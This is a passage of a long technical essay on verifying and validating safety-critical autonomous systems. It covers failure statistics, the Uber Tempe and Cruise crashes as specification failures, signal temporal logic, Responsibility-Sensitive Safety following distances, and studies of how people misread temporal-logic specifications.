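# Verification and Validation of Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems: Specifying Behaviour, Characterising Failure and Explaining Learned Controllers

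## What verification and validation mean for a machine that acts by itself

Engineers verify and validate a machine before people trust their lives to it. Verification means checking that a system meets its written specification. Validation means checking that the system, and the specification itself, serve the intended purpose in the real environment. Engineers have long done both when building aircraft, cars and medical devices, using methods developed for fixed designs in environments they could describe. Many of these machines now use learned controllers, whose behaviour comes from training on data or from trial and error, and may change again after they go into service.

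A joiner who has built a bookcase from a customer's drawing can check it in two ways. Measuring the shelves to confirm that they are 28 centimetres apart, as drawn, is verification. Trying to fit the customer's 31-centimetre atlases on them is validation. The bookcase fails validation because the drawing was wrong, even though the joiner followed it correctly. The slides of Old Dominion University's *Verification and Validation* express this difference as two questions: "Are we building the product right" and "Are we building the right product".

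The literature uses "verification" and "validation" inconsistently. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), for example, define "safety validation" as ensuring that a system operates correctly and safely in its environment, but they measure this against a specification, so their term also covers much of verification.

Autonomy makes both verification and validation harder. In *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development*, Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues (2025) distinguish an automated system, which follows a sequence of actions its engineers fixed in advance, from an autonomous one, which chooses its own actions based on goals, skills and experience. An engineer can read a fixed sequence line by line, but an autonomous machine has no such sequence to read, because its behaviour depends on what happens around it.

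### A car approaches a crosswalk

A simple scene, in which a self-driving car approaches a crosswalk where a pedestrian is waiting, is enough to illustrate all the basic vocabulary. *Algorithms for black-box safety validation* (Corso, 2021) tested a driving policy in a scene of this sort.

The system under test is the car's controller, sensors and actuators. The environment is everything else, including the road, the light and the pedestrian. A disturbance is anything uncertain that the environment does to the system, such as noise in a sensor reading or the pedestrian's choice of when to step out.

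Time runs in small steps. At each step the world is in some state. For example, the car may be 30 metres from the crosswalk, travelling at 12 metres per second, with the pedestrian at the kerb. The sensors turn that state into an observation, which may place the pedestrian half a metre from where she stands, or miss her. The controller uses the observation to compute an action, such as braking at 3 metres per second squared. The action and the next disturbance together produce the next state, and the cycle repeats. A trajectory is the whole sequence of states, observations and actions in one run.

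Engineers call a controller and its environment, each responding to the other, a closed loop. Small disturbances can have large effects in such a loop. Suppose a car travelling at 12 metres per second starts to brake for a pedestrian 30 metres before a crosswalk and stops in 24 metres, 6 metres short of it. If the sensors miss the pedestrian for one second, the car travels 12 metres before it starts to brake and, braking at the same rate, stops 6 metres beyond the crosswalk. The pedestrian also reacts to the car, and may step out sooner because it seems to be slowing. A test of the camera alone would miss most of these effects.

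A specification is a statement of intended behaviour precise enough to determine whether any given trajectory complies. "While a pedestrian is on the crosswalk, a moving car stays at least two metres away from her" is a specification, whereas "Drive carefully near pedestrians" is too vague to be one. Engineers can write specifications in formal languages like signal temporal logic, which handles quantities that change over time. A failure is any trajectory that violates the specification. A system can pass verification and still be useless if its specification leaves out part of what the system should do. For example, a car that stops 40 metres before the first crosswalk and never moves again satisfies the two-metre rule.

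Finally, the operational design domain is the stated set of conditions in which the maker intends the system to work, such as city streets with a speed limit of 50 kilometres per hour, in daylight and without snow. A claim of safety applies only under those conditions.

### What one can ask about failure

Falsification is the search for a trajectory that violates the specification. Finding one shows that the system can fail. An unsuccessful search is much weaker evidence that the system cannot fail, because it may have missed a violating trajectory.

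Engineers usually also want to know the most likely way for the system to fail. Almost any car would hit a pedestrian who sprints out from behind a van just as two sensors drop out, but a designer learns more from a failure that needs only an ordinary pedestrian and a little glare. Finding the most likely failure requires a probability model of the disturbances. So does calculating how often the system fails, which means adding up the probability of all the trajectories that violate the specification. Engineers also want to distinguish kinds of failure, because late detection, a wrong guess about the pedestrian's intentions and a poor estimate of grip on a wet road may cause the same collision but need different repairs.

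The most ambitious goal is to rule out failure, which formal verification attempts by mathematical proof or exhaustive computation. The result applies to a model of the system, and validation checks whether that model matches the real world.

The published version of *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Corso and colleagues, concentrates on falsification, the most likely failure and the failure probability. Autonomous systems are often too complex for formal proof, and testing them on real roads or in real airspace can be too dangerous during development. The current synthesis of the field is *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Mykel Kochenderfer, Sydney Katz, Corso and Robert Moss, due from MIT Press in November 2026. According to Penguin Random House, the book starts with how to formulate a validation problem, then covers falsification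 and the estimation of failure probability, followed by reachability analysis (computing every state a system can reach), explainability and monitoring during operation.

### Why not just drive it and count?

Engineers need these methods because they can't put the system into service and watch it for long enough to count rare and terrible failures. A short derivation shows why.

Suppose a system fails with the same probability p on every trial, independently of the other trials. A trial can be a mile, a flight hour or one approach to a crosswalk. The chance of n trials in a row without failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. How large could p be before a clean record became a real surprise, something with only a 5% chance of happening? Set (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and take logarithms:

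n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three, which says that if no failures occur in n trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about 3/n. After 100 approaches to the crosswalk without a failure, that bound is still about 3%, an unacceptable failure rate for a car.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the research organisation RAND, applied the underlying formula to road deaths. In 2013, American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to cover without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover it.

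That is the best case, in which the car kills nobody during the test. To estimate the actual death rate to within 20% with 95% confidence, the testers would have to observe about (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, where 1.96 is the standard multiplier for that confidence level. The number is large because the relative precision of a count improves only with its square root. At the human rate, 96 deaths correspond to 8.8 billion miles, or some 400 years for the same hundred cars, and a safer car would take even longer to test.

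Test-driving still has some value on this account. Reported injuries occur at a rate of 77 per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough evidence on injuries. A commercial fleet of a thousand cars, driving at the same pace, could also cover 275 million miles in about fifteen months. But the public would be sharing the road with the cars throughout, and the evidence would come too late to inform the decision to deploy them. Kalra and Paddock add in a footnote that their benchmark suits a car that can drive anywhere a human can. They note that a car confined to an operational design domain of easy roads in good weather needs a human benchmark from the same roads and weather.

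Aviation has a much harder target. According to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), the most frequently quoted requirement is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours for civil transport aircraft. At the time, this requirement excluded software faults. By the rule of three, showing that an aircraft meets it takes 3 billion hours without such a failure, which is about 342,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously, or 342 years for a thousand. The requirement is still reasonable, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has roughly a one in ten chance of suffering such a failure over a 30-year life, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

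### Attempts to get round the arithmetic

Butler and Finelli (1993), at NASA's Langley Research Center, examined the obvious ways around this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They first answered the objection that it makes no sense to speak of a failure rate for software, because software does not wear out. They argued that the faults are in the program from the start, but the environment supplies random inputs, so the faulty responses occur at random.

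Running many copies at once shortens testing, but it can still take too long. If a system has a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, a tester with a single unit would wait over 1.1 million years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 units, the average wait would still be 114 years.

Another idea is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 with one bug removed to below 0.0008 with six removed. Butler and Finelli fitted a line to the logarithms of those figures and extended it. If the line held that far, which nobody could check, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the last of them would take around 340,000 years of running.

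Redundancy works well for hardware but less well for software, because programmers working separately make similar mistakes. In one common arrangement, three teams write the same program and a majority vote decides the output. If each version failed independently once in a million runs, two or more would fail together only about three times in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. To confirm that joint failures are rare enough in a particular system, a tester has to watch for them directly, which takes as long as testing the whole system.

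Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by a different argument. For an observer who starts with no opinion about a system and sees it run for t₀ hours without failure, the probability that it survives a further t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, there is an even chance of a failure within the next 1,000. For the same chance of surviving a further billion hours, the system must already have run for a billion without failure. A strong prior belief in the system's reliability reduces the testing needed, but the conclusion then rests mostly on that belief. To conclude from 1,000 hours of testing that the system will probably last a million, an observer must have more or less believed it beforehand.

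Such a belief might come from the record of the development method. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, the same reasoning gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that it will succeed next time, so ten successes leave one chance in twelve that the eleventh product falls short. Overload tests work well for bridges but not for software, which fails on peculiar combinations of inputs and often has no single stress to increase. Proof helps more, although it applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings.

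Cheap computing has changed these limits. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on*, agreed that simulation now makes very long tests feasible. The main doubts are then whether the test set-up is faithful and whether the program that marks each run as pass or fail is correct. They also complained that people kept citing them for a fixed numerical ceiling they had never proposed. How much a tester can show depends on the system, the evidence and the confidence required.

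Some engineers they respected refused to assign probabilities to design faults. Others argued that because a statistical demonstration was impossible, software could be approved on good practice alone. They replied that the two camps disagree about which practices make accidents rarer, and that this is itself a question about probabilities. The reply seems sound, but it does not supply the missing data. In June 2025, Strigini's *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* described expensive analyses of how improbable accidents are as "so often wrong". So engineers draw on searches for failures, simulation, proofs and monitoring as well as operating hours. For many systems they assemble the results in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

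### When the system does not hold still

Every calculation so far has assumed that p stays the same, but changing the software can change p. Strictly speaking, the clean record then applies only to the old version. Most changes are improvements, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that the harm a bad fix can do has no upper limit. The only way they can see to become confident in a fix from operation is to run the new version for a long time without trouble. The old evidence keeps some value, depending on how sure one is that the change did not make things worse.

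This bears differently on three sorts of machine that the phrase "a system that learns" tends to run together.

A learned controller can be frozen after training, which means its maker fixes the numbers inside the neural network before installing it. The controller then stays the same, like any other program, so miles driven without failure add up as evidence about it. It is still hard to check, because nobody wrote its behaviour down as rules that an inspector could compare with the specification. Its surroundings can also come to differ from the data it was trained on, even though the network does not change.

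When a maker updates a controller every few weeks, each release is frozen but none stays in service for long. Kalra and Paddock's fleet of a hundred cars, driving without pause, would cover about 1.7 million miles in four weeks. If nothing went wrong, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about 180 per 100 million miles. That is close to the human rate of reported crashes, which is 190. The human death rate is more than 160 times lower than that bound, so four weeks without a failure would provide almost no evidence about how the release compares with human drivers on deaths. Any stronger claim for the new release has to rely on the record of earlier releases, and the maker must justify applying that record to the new one.

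**An adaptive system** keeps changing its control behaviour during use, as when a flight controller retunes itself in the air after damage to a wing. Here p can vary from one moment to the next. Butler and Finelli concluded that failure rates that vary with time need even more testing, since the tester would have to put the system into a representative state for each point in the mission and restart testing from there. Two aircraft that left the factory identical may also behave differently a month later, so failure-free hours on one are weak evidence about the other. In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) still list teams of robots that adapt or reconfigure themselves among the open challenges, and they describe the assurance of autonomous systems in general as unresolved.

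## Uber's test car in Tempe, 2018: writing down intended behaviour

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was a Volvo SUV running an experimental driving system from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, supervised by a paid operator in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the system's data. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) traces the last seconds before the collision in steps of about a tenth of a second.

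The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. The car behaved as designed for most of those last seconds, so the case is mainly about specification.

### The last six seconds

The road was dry and had working street lights. The car was travelling at 44 mph in the right-hand lane, where the limit was 45. Uber allowed tests in Tempe on mapped roads at up to 45 mph, by day or night, in most weather other than heavy rain and snow, so the crash happened inside the system's operational design domain. The radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) ahead and already in the road.

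The system labelled each detected object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". The label supplied a likely goal, for example that a vehicle in a lane would continue along that lane. The system predicted the object's path from this goal and the object's earlier positions, known as its tracking history. It discarded this history whenever the label changed. An object labelled "other" had no goal, and the system treated it as stationary.

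| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other by turns | Left lane and stationary by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
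| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The woman was walking across the road throughout, but each time the system changed her label, it lost the evidence that she was crossing. When it kept a label long enough to predict her movement, it predicted that she would move along the lane, because vehicles and bicycles usually do. It never labelled her a pedestrian. Even that label might not have led it to predict that she would cross, because the designers had not assigned a crossing goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. The system could still infer a crossing from a pedestrian's speed, but only while the pedestrian's label stayed the same.

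At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer right, around the pedestrian. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and the system treated the situation as an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision would require braking above 7 m/s², or a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the system waited one second before braking. Uber called this "action suppression" and had added it because a false alarm could make the car brake violently when there was no hazard. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began.

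When the second was up, 0.2 seconds before impact, the system still could not avoid the collision within its braking limits. Its designers had not let it brake hard just to make a crash less severe, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph. The operator had been looking down for about five of the last six seconds, and her phone was streaming a television show.

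The earlier mistakes in prediction mattered more than the one-second delay. Without the delay, the car would still have had only 1.2 seconds to brake. If braking can build up by only 5 m/s³, it takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², so in the time left the car could have slowed by about ½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 metres per second, or 8 mph. If it had started braking when the radar first detected her, a gentle, steady 1.8 m/s² would have stopped it before it reached her.

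### Missing requirements and broken ones

A Stanford AI Lab post on safety validation lists missing requirements and implementation bugs as separate sources of failure. The Tempe crash involved several missing requirements and few clear implementation bugs.

Nobody had required the system to allow for people crossing between crosswalks, or to keep an object's movement history when its label changed. Uber had good reason to expect jaywalkers. Its operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered them, and closed-course training had taught the operators to watch for them. The fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times.

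The car did meet other requirements, but they were bad ones. As specified, it delayed braking for one second and did not brake hard when a crash was unavoidable. Uber had also set the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's own system was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brake module had no way to rank their commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk with the factory system on. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

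The operator broke the clearest requirement, since Uber banned phone use and told operators to watch the road. The NTSB gave her distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's weak supervision as a contributing factor, because the company filmed its operators but rarely looked at the recordings. It is harder to say whether the software's wrong labels broke a requirement or showed that one was missing. The NTSB traced them to a design that made no allowance for jaywalkers, but they also look like an error of perception, because the software had a category for pedestrians and failed to put one in it.

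An engineer verifying the car against its design could therefore have passed much of the behaviour that led to the death, but validation should have caught it. After the crash Uber removed the delay, let braking build up four times as fast, kept each object's tracking history when its label changed, and added crossing the road as a possible goal for pedestrians wherever they were. It then simulated the crash with the new software, which recognised the woman at 88 metres and braked in time. This was Uber's own test on the one case it already knew about, so it provides little evidence about anything else the designers had left out.

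### Signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic (STL), which lets a computer check requirements on a recorded or simulated trajectory, starts from inequalities on measured quantities, such as d > 2, where d is the distance to a pedestrian in metres. It joins them with "and", "or", "not" and "implies", and adds three operators about time. Each has a window [a,b], in seconds from the present moment:

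- G[a,b] φ, "always": φ holds at every moment in the window.
- F[a,b] φ, "eventually": φ holds at one moment in the window at least.
- φ U[a,b] ψ, "until": ψ holds at some moment in the window, and φ holds from now up to that moment.

"For the next minute, stay more than 2 metres away" becomes G[0,60](d > 2). The operators also nest. A requirement that Uber lacked might read

G[0,60](person in the car's path → F[0,0.5](braking ≥ 3 m/s²))

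which means that at any time in the next minute, if a person is in the car's path, the car brakes at 3 m/s² or more within half a second. A one-second wait before braking would violate it.

A small choice in a formula can rule out behaviour the designer wanted. Suppose a designer wants the car to stay stopped until a pedestrian reaches the kerb and writes (speed = 0) U[0,20] (pedestrian on kerb). If the pedestrian takes 25 seconds, the car violates the formula even if it stays stopped the whole time, because "until" requires the pedestrian to reach the kerb within 20 seconds.

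The robustness value of a formula measures how far it is from the boundary between true and false, which a yes-or-no verdict does not show. For d > 2 at one moment, it is d − 2. "Always" takes the smallest value in its window and "eventually" the largest. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. For each moment in its window, "φ until ψ" takes the smaller of ψ's value then and φ's lowest value up to then, and it keeps the largest result.

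Under the rule "always stay more than 2 metres away", a car that records distances of 9, 5, 3.5 and 2.6 metres has margins of 7, 3, 1.5 and 0.6 metres. The robustness value is the smallest margin, +0.6, so the car complied with 60 centimetres to spare. Distances of 9, 5, 3 and 1.2 metres give margins of 7, 3, 1 and −0.8, so the robustness value is −0.8 and the trajectory is a failure. If the rule had been "eventually", the second trajectory would have scored +7, its largest margin.

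A search for failures can use this number as a guide, changing the disturbances to push it below zero. But the number reflects only the worst moment, so passing close to a pedestrian once can score the same as staying that close for a minute. When a formula combines a distance with a speed, which of the two values is smaller depends on their units. If the car records its distance only every half second, evaluating the formula will not reveal what happened between recordings.

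Engineers sometimes adjust the measure for these reasons. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for driving systems, formalises 19 driving rules and gives each a violation score, which is positive when a car breaks the rule. For leaving the drivable area, the natural measure is how much of the car is outside. That number stops growing once the whole car is off the road, so *ScenicRules* adds the square of the car's distance from the road. For keeping clear of other vehicles, it offers a choice between the largest breach and the sum of all breaches, both reasonable readings of the rule. If one car comes 1 metre too close for a single time step and another comes 0.3 metres too close for five steps, the first is worse by the largest breach (1 against 0.3) and the second is worse by the sum (1.5 against 1).

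### A safe following distance, derived

The gap a driver needs behind another car depends on speed, so a fixed distance is a poor rule. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from the driving-technology company Mobileye, uses a formula instead. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) builds RSS on five common-sense rules: do not hit someone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, give right of way rather than take it, be careful where you cannot see far, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

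The required following distance is based on the worst case that the rear driver has to allow for. The front car, travelling at speed w, brakes as hard as the model permits, at a rate B. The rear car, travelling at speed v, takes a response time ρ to react and may accelerate at up to a during that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least b until it stops.

During the response time the rear car covers vρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v + aρ. Braking from there takes (v + aρ)²/2b. The front car meanwhile covers w²/2B. The gap at the start has to make up the difference:

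d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − w²/2B

or zero if this comes out negative. It is enough to compare where the two cars stop. Once their speeds are equal, the front car is the slower one from then on, so the gap only shrinks until both are at rest. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

Suppose two cars are both travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The rear car accelerates at 3 m/s² during its response time of 0.5 seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.4 metres before it brakes and 57.8 metres while braking, and the front car covers 25 metres, so the safe distance is 43.2 metres.

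If the gap becomes too small, RSS also requires the car to brake at rate b or harder after the response time, until the gap is safe again. A car that starts with a safe gap and follows this rule either recovers a safe gap or stops without a collision, and then the same argument applies again. When several cars are nearby, the planner calculates an acceleration limit for each one and obeys the strictest. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed the result for braking and following with KeYmaera X, a program for proving theorems about systems that mix continuous motion with discrete decisions.

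The proof is sound, but its assumptions need testing against real roads. If the gap stays at 43.2 metres but the front car brakes at 9 m/s² instead of 8, the rear car hits it at 17 km/h (4.7 m/s). If the front car hits something solid and stops instantly, the rear car hits it at 51 km/h, and preventing that collision would take a gap of 68.2 metres. The rear car's response time and braking matter at least as much. A response time of 1.5 seconds increases the safe distance to 83 metres. If instead a wet road cuts the rear car's braking to 3 m/s² while the front car can still brake at 8, the safe distance is 62 metres.

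Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a rear car cannot determine how hard the car in front can brake. Allowing for infinitely hard braking means treating every car ahead as if it were standing still, which would stop traffic from flowing normally. They want regulators to set the values. Disagreements about whether a car is safe would then be about four numbers, which seems an improvement because people can measure braking and argue about it openly.

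RSS also helps with learned controllers because it does not depend on how the planner works. A maker can hold each retrained version to the same rule, even though the old version's failure-free miles count only partly as evidence for the new one. The braking and response times still need rechecking when the tyres, roads or sensors change.

### Ranking rules that conflict

A car that can obey each rule separately may still be unable to obey them all at once. Chang and colleagues describe a Waymo car that had to swerve into the next lane to avoid hitting a scooter rider who had fallen in front of it. Many test suites combine such objectives in a weighted sum, so enough small gains in comfort or progress can outweigh a serious breach.

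*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) proposed ranking the rules instead. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority that may deliberately be left incomplete. In *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), one rule may rank above another, two rules may rank equally, or two rules may not be ranked against each other. A legislature might put avoiding collisions above staying in lane and leave the developer to decide between comfort and progress. The 2019 paper proposed that national regulation should ideally set the main priorities after public debate, with developers filling in the rest until the order is complete.

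To compare trajectories, Chang and colleagues give each rule a weight of 2ᵐ, where m is the number of rules ranked below it, and add up the weights of the rules that a trajectory breaks. In their four-rule example, the weights are 8, 4, 1 and 1, so a car that collides and also passes too close on the right scores 8 + 1 = 9. Powers of two ensure that breaking a rule always adds more to the score than breaking every rule below it, here 8 against 4 + 1 + 1. However, two rules that are not ranked against each other still get different weights if one has more rules below it, so the score can rank trajectories that the rulebook leaves unranked. The score also ignores how badly the car broke each rule, which is measured by separate violation scores. For collisions, those scores use the kinetic energy transferred.

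Chang and colleagues' work is among the newest attempts to formalise the rules of the road, and it contains a rule close to the one missing in Tempe. If a car is heading for a pedestrian or cyclist faster than a set speed and will come too close, it must slow down sufficiently. They also tested the specification itself, which few earlier efforts had done, by comparing its rankings of driving trajectories with people's stated preferences. They report that the two agree well, and that their simulated scenes, some based on real collision reports, expose failures in existing driving systems. Agreement on the trajectories people judged is some evidence that the rules are right, but it cannot show that the list is complete, and they do not claim that it is.

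Other projects have found similar limits. Farrell and colleagues' 2026 collection of case studies includes a robotic arm for catching space debris. Its engineers wrote 20 requirements in FRET, a tool that translates restricted English into temporal logic. Some requirements appeared satisfied in simulation but ran into the limits of the physical hardware. Another case study, on urban driving, treats ambiguous traffic rules and competing goals as subjects of ongoing research.

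### "Pedestrian", "reasonable", "yield"

Intended behaviour is hard to write down partly because of ordinary words such as "pedestrian". A formula that begins "for every pedestrian" can be applied only once the pedestrians have been identified. This is easy in a simulator, because the program placed them there. On the road, the car's software has to identify them, and in Tempe it settled on "bicycle" for a woman walking beside one, so even a perfect rule about pedestrians would not have been applied to her. Specifying how camera pixels should be turned into labels is harder still, as a later case about a camera-steered aircraft shows.

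The term "reasonable" comes from law. RSS interprets the duty of care, the legal principle that people should take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Courts decide what counts as reasonable case by case, and the standard changes over time, but RSS has to fix it in advance, as a braking rate or a response time. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which restates RSS in a logic of obligations and permissions, treats the line between assertive and aggressive driving as social because it depends on what a particular society accepts. The paper does not cover general traffic law.

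The word "yield" does not specify a distance or time. Arizona law requires a pedestrian who crosses outside a crosswalk to yield to all vehicles on the roadway, but it also requires drivers to "exercise due care to avoid colliding with any pedestrian on any roadway". Both rules applied in Tempe, and if a programmer had formalised only the first, the specification would have allowed the car to keep going.

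RSS combines the two. Cars may have priority on such a road, but if a pedestrian steps out while an approaching car is still at a safe distance, the car must brake and let them cross. With the figures used above, a car at 44 mph needs about 67 metres to react and stop, and the woman was already in the road when the car was 107 metres away. On this reading, the Tempe car had to give way, although the NTSB concluded that she had broken Arizona law by crossing there.

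The numbers in a specification need checking too. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that a pedestrian standing still could move 50 centimetres before stopping. They give roughly 15 metres for a pedestrian running at 10 km/h, but the formula above gives about 5 metres with the same delay, acceleration and braking.

### Pulling over in San Francisco

Uber's rules left out a common event. In October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, caused harm by following a rule meant to make it safe after a collision. A human driver in San Francisco had hit a woman crossing the street and thrown her into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries. In its recall notice the following month, Cruise said the software had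 mistaken the collision for a side impact, after which the car was meant to move out of traffic.

An Arizona order of March 2018 required driverless cars that suffer a failure to reach a "minimal risk condition", which it described as "a reasonably safe state, such as bringing the vehicle to a complete stop". Moving out of traffic is usually sensible, so a designer might write this requirement as F[0,30](at the kerb and speed = 0). The San Francisco car could have satisfied that formula while dragging someone, because F ("eventually") puts no condition on what happens before the car reaches the kerb and stops.

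The missing condition, that the car must not move while a person is under it or touching it, is easy to add. To meet it, the car would have to detect that she was there.

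## An experiment on whether people can check a formal specification

A computer can check any trajectory against the pull-over formula from the San Francisco case, but a person has to notice what the formula leaves out. Researchers often assume that people will notice such omissions, and they call formal specifications "interpretable" because every symbol has a fixed meaning. Fixed meanings make a specification precise, so there is no doubt about which trajectories comply, but people understand the specification only if they can tell which ones do. Only experiments on readers can show whether they can.

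In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023), Siu, Leahy and Mann of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, looked for such experiments in 25 papers that claimed temporal logic is interpretable. Three of the papers cited social science in support, but none of the 25 had tested the claim on anyone other than its authors. Some formulas in this literature come from programs that infer rules from recorded data. One contains G[470,491](z < 1.69), meaning that a quantity z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491. This is exact, but a reader can't tell from it whether the rule is a good one.

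### Capture the flag

Siu and his colleagues then asked 62 adults to validate specifications for a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team wins by reaching a flag and bringing it home while avoiding any red agents, which stand still. Each item showed a starting map and a specification in STL that limited the plans blue could follow. Participants chose one of three answers and rated their confidence in it: every permitted plan wins, no plan can meet the specification, or some permitted plan loses.

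Most participants were volunteers from the general public, but the researchers also recruited from formal-methods research groups. They counted 13 people as familiar with formal methods, after lowering some self-ratings because a few people had mistaken everyday arithmetic for formal logic. Everyone received an explanation of the notation and practised with feedback before judging 30 items. Some items showed the raw formula, others an indented English version, and others a decision tree.

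The average score was 13.6 out of 30 (45%), with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "every permitted plan wins" each time could have expected to score 15.

Participants preferred the English version but did no better with it, so unfamiliar symbols can't have been the main obstacle. The length and nesting depth of the formulas had no detectable effect on performance either, although no formula had more than 49 symbols. Familiarity with formal methods helped a little.

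Participants recognised valid specifications more often than not, but they usually failed to notice when a specification permitted a losing plan. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias and suggest that participants may have stopped checking once they found one winning plan. In safety work, this error is more dangerous than rejecting a valid specification, because the reviewer approves a specification that permits harm.

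Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Those unfamiliar with formal methods were about an eighth of a standard deviation more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. The 13 participants familiar with formal methods were very confident in both cases, with no detectable difference, although a modest difference could go undetected in such a small group.

### An item to try

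Here is a simple item of the same kind. A blue robot starts at home. To win, it must reach the flag and then return home within 20 steps, without ever coming within one square of a stationary red robot. The specification is

F[0,10](at flag) and F[0,20](at home) and G[0,20](distance to red > 1)

Does every trajectory that meets it win? Consider two candidates:

- Trajectory A: the robot reaches the flag at step 8, retraces its path and is home at step 16. It never comes closer to red than three squares.
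- Trajectory B: the robot takes the same path to the flag, arrives at step 8 and stays there.

Trajectory A meets the specification and wins, but trajectory B also meets it and loses, so the specification is invalid. The robot was at home at step 0, which lies inside the window [0,20], so the second condition was true before the robot moved. Replacing the first two conditions with F[0,10](at flag and F[0,10](at home)) repairs the specification, because the robot must then be home at some point after being at the flag.

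### What people get wrong about "eventually" and "until"

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied similar mistakes in linear temporal logic (LTL), an older relative of STL. LTL describes a sequence of steps at which simple statements are true or false, without STL's time windows and measured quantities. Like STL, it has the operators "always", "eventually" and "until", but it also has X, which means "at the next step". The project began after a robotics speaker made a mistake in a short introduction to LTL and neither he nor his audience, who knew some LTL, noticed it.

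After a first round to develop the questions, the experimenters tested two classes of students who had studied LTL and a group of researchers who had used it. The table gives the share of wrong answers.

| Task | 57 students, 2021 | 29 researchers, 2021 | 11 students, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Put English into a formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

The most common error in writing formulas was leaving out "always". Without its outer G, the operator for "always", the braking requirement suggested for the Tempe car would apply only at the instant the test began. Half the 2021 students and nine of the eleven in 2022 also misread "until", thinking that "red until green" could hold even if green never came.

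Another task was to write a formula meaning that a red light is on in exactly one state. Several people, including researchers, wrote F(red and X(G(not red))), which requires the light to be on in some state and off in every later state. A light that flashes five times and then stays off also satisfies this formula. They seem to have pictured the first time the light comes on, but F ("eventually") can refer to any time. Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper.

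### Making people show their work

The Lincoln Laboratory group next tried active learning, a teaching method in which students do something with the material instead of only reading it. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, gave 55 people a simpler game, in which a robot had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming too close to red players. Participants now chose between only two answers, valid or invalid, so guessing would score 50% and the results are not comparable with the earlier 45%.

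A control group only had to answer whether the specification was valid. Two other groups had to draw trajectories first. They drew three winning trajectories that followed the specification before answering "valid", or one losing trajectory that followed it before answering "invalid". For one of these groups, a program rejected any trajectory that broke the specification.

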